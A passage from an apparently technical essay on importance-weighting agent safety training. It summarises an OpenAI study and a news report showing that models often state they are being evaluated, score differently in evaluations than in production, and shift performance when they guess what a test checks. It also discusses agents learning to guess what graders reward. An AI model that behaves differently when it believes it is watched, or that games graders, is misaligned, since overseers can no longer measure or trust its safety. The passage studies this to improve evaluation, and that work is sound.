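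DSIR selects fixed documents, though, and Byrd, Lipton and Vo weighted labelled examples. None of these experiments involved training an agent or measuring whether it became safer, so the case for weighting agent training rests mostly on the algebra and on the theory of simpler models.

### When the agent behaves differently in the same situation

A recent OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), gives a reason for caution unrelated to how well a network responds to weights. The study compared how six models behaved in safety evaluations and in production situations that tested a similar decision. It did not compare training environments with deployment, but the problem it found could affect training environments too.

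Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a news report on the research, describes how six models performed in an evaluation and in production cases from anonymised Codex logs. The evaluation measured whether an agent respects warnings that it meets during a task. All six models did worse in the evaluation, with success rates 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower than in production. In 57.0 to 83.7% of evaluation cases, the models' reasoning included a statement that they were being evaluated, compared with 4.6 to 23.5% of production cases.

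Recognising a test doesn't seem to have lowered the scores. When Hsu and Arnesen told the agent only that it was in an evaluation, its performance didn't change significantly. Telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted performance substantially, in opposite directions. The pattern was the same when the models guessed the objective themselves. According to Infobae, attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. A model that made the second guess may have taken the warning itself for a planted instruction and ignored it.

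The guesses alone would be weak evidence, because a model might guess wrongly on the harder cases. The experiment with stated objectives makes a causal explanation more convincing. The size of the gap is less certain. Hsu and Arnesen could only approximately match evaluation cases to production cases, so some of the gap may come from differences between the tasks.

A gap of this kind breaks the covariate shift assumption, so importance weights can't correct it. Let f_train(c) and f_deploy(c) be the agent's failure rates in the same context c in the two settings. Even with the exact density ratio, the error that remains in the predicted deployment failure rate is

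E_deploy[ f_deploy(c) − f_train(c) ]

The ratio does not appear in this expression because it corrects how often each context occurs, not what the agent does there. Suppose the coding agent fails on 30% of destructive commands in training but 10% in deployment. Weighting then predicts 3 such failures in 10,000 sessions, three times the true number. This mistake is hard to see in the overall failure rate, which is predicted to be 2.82% when the true rate is 2.80%. Weighting can also underestimate failures, since an agent that correctly guesses a test's objective could look safer in training than it is in deployment.

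The weights may do more harm to learning than to measurement. If an agent fails a training task because it has misread what the task is testing, it can earn more reward either by respecting warnings or by getting better at guessing what the grader rewards. Both earn the same reward, so a larger weight strengthens whichever one the agent picks up. Hsu and Arnesen didn't test this, but the size of the shift when they named the objective makes it plausible.

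Weights can help a little if some training environments look realistic and others look like tests. Suppose that 5% of training contexts lack the signs of a test, compared with 90% of deployment contexts. A classifier that detects those signs gives the realistic contexts a weight of 18 and the others a weight of about 0.1. The agent then learns mainly from situations in which it behaves as it would in deployment, but the effective sample size of 10,000 episodes falls to about 620. Making more of the environments realistic would have the same effect without discarding most of the data.

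Comparisons between models seem to carry over to deployment better than absolute rates do. OpenAI reports that models with higher scores on the evaluation also tended to do better in production. This evidence is only suggestive because it covers six models, but a developer choosing between two versions of an agent may still be able to pick the better one using training environments that predict both failure rates badly.
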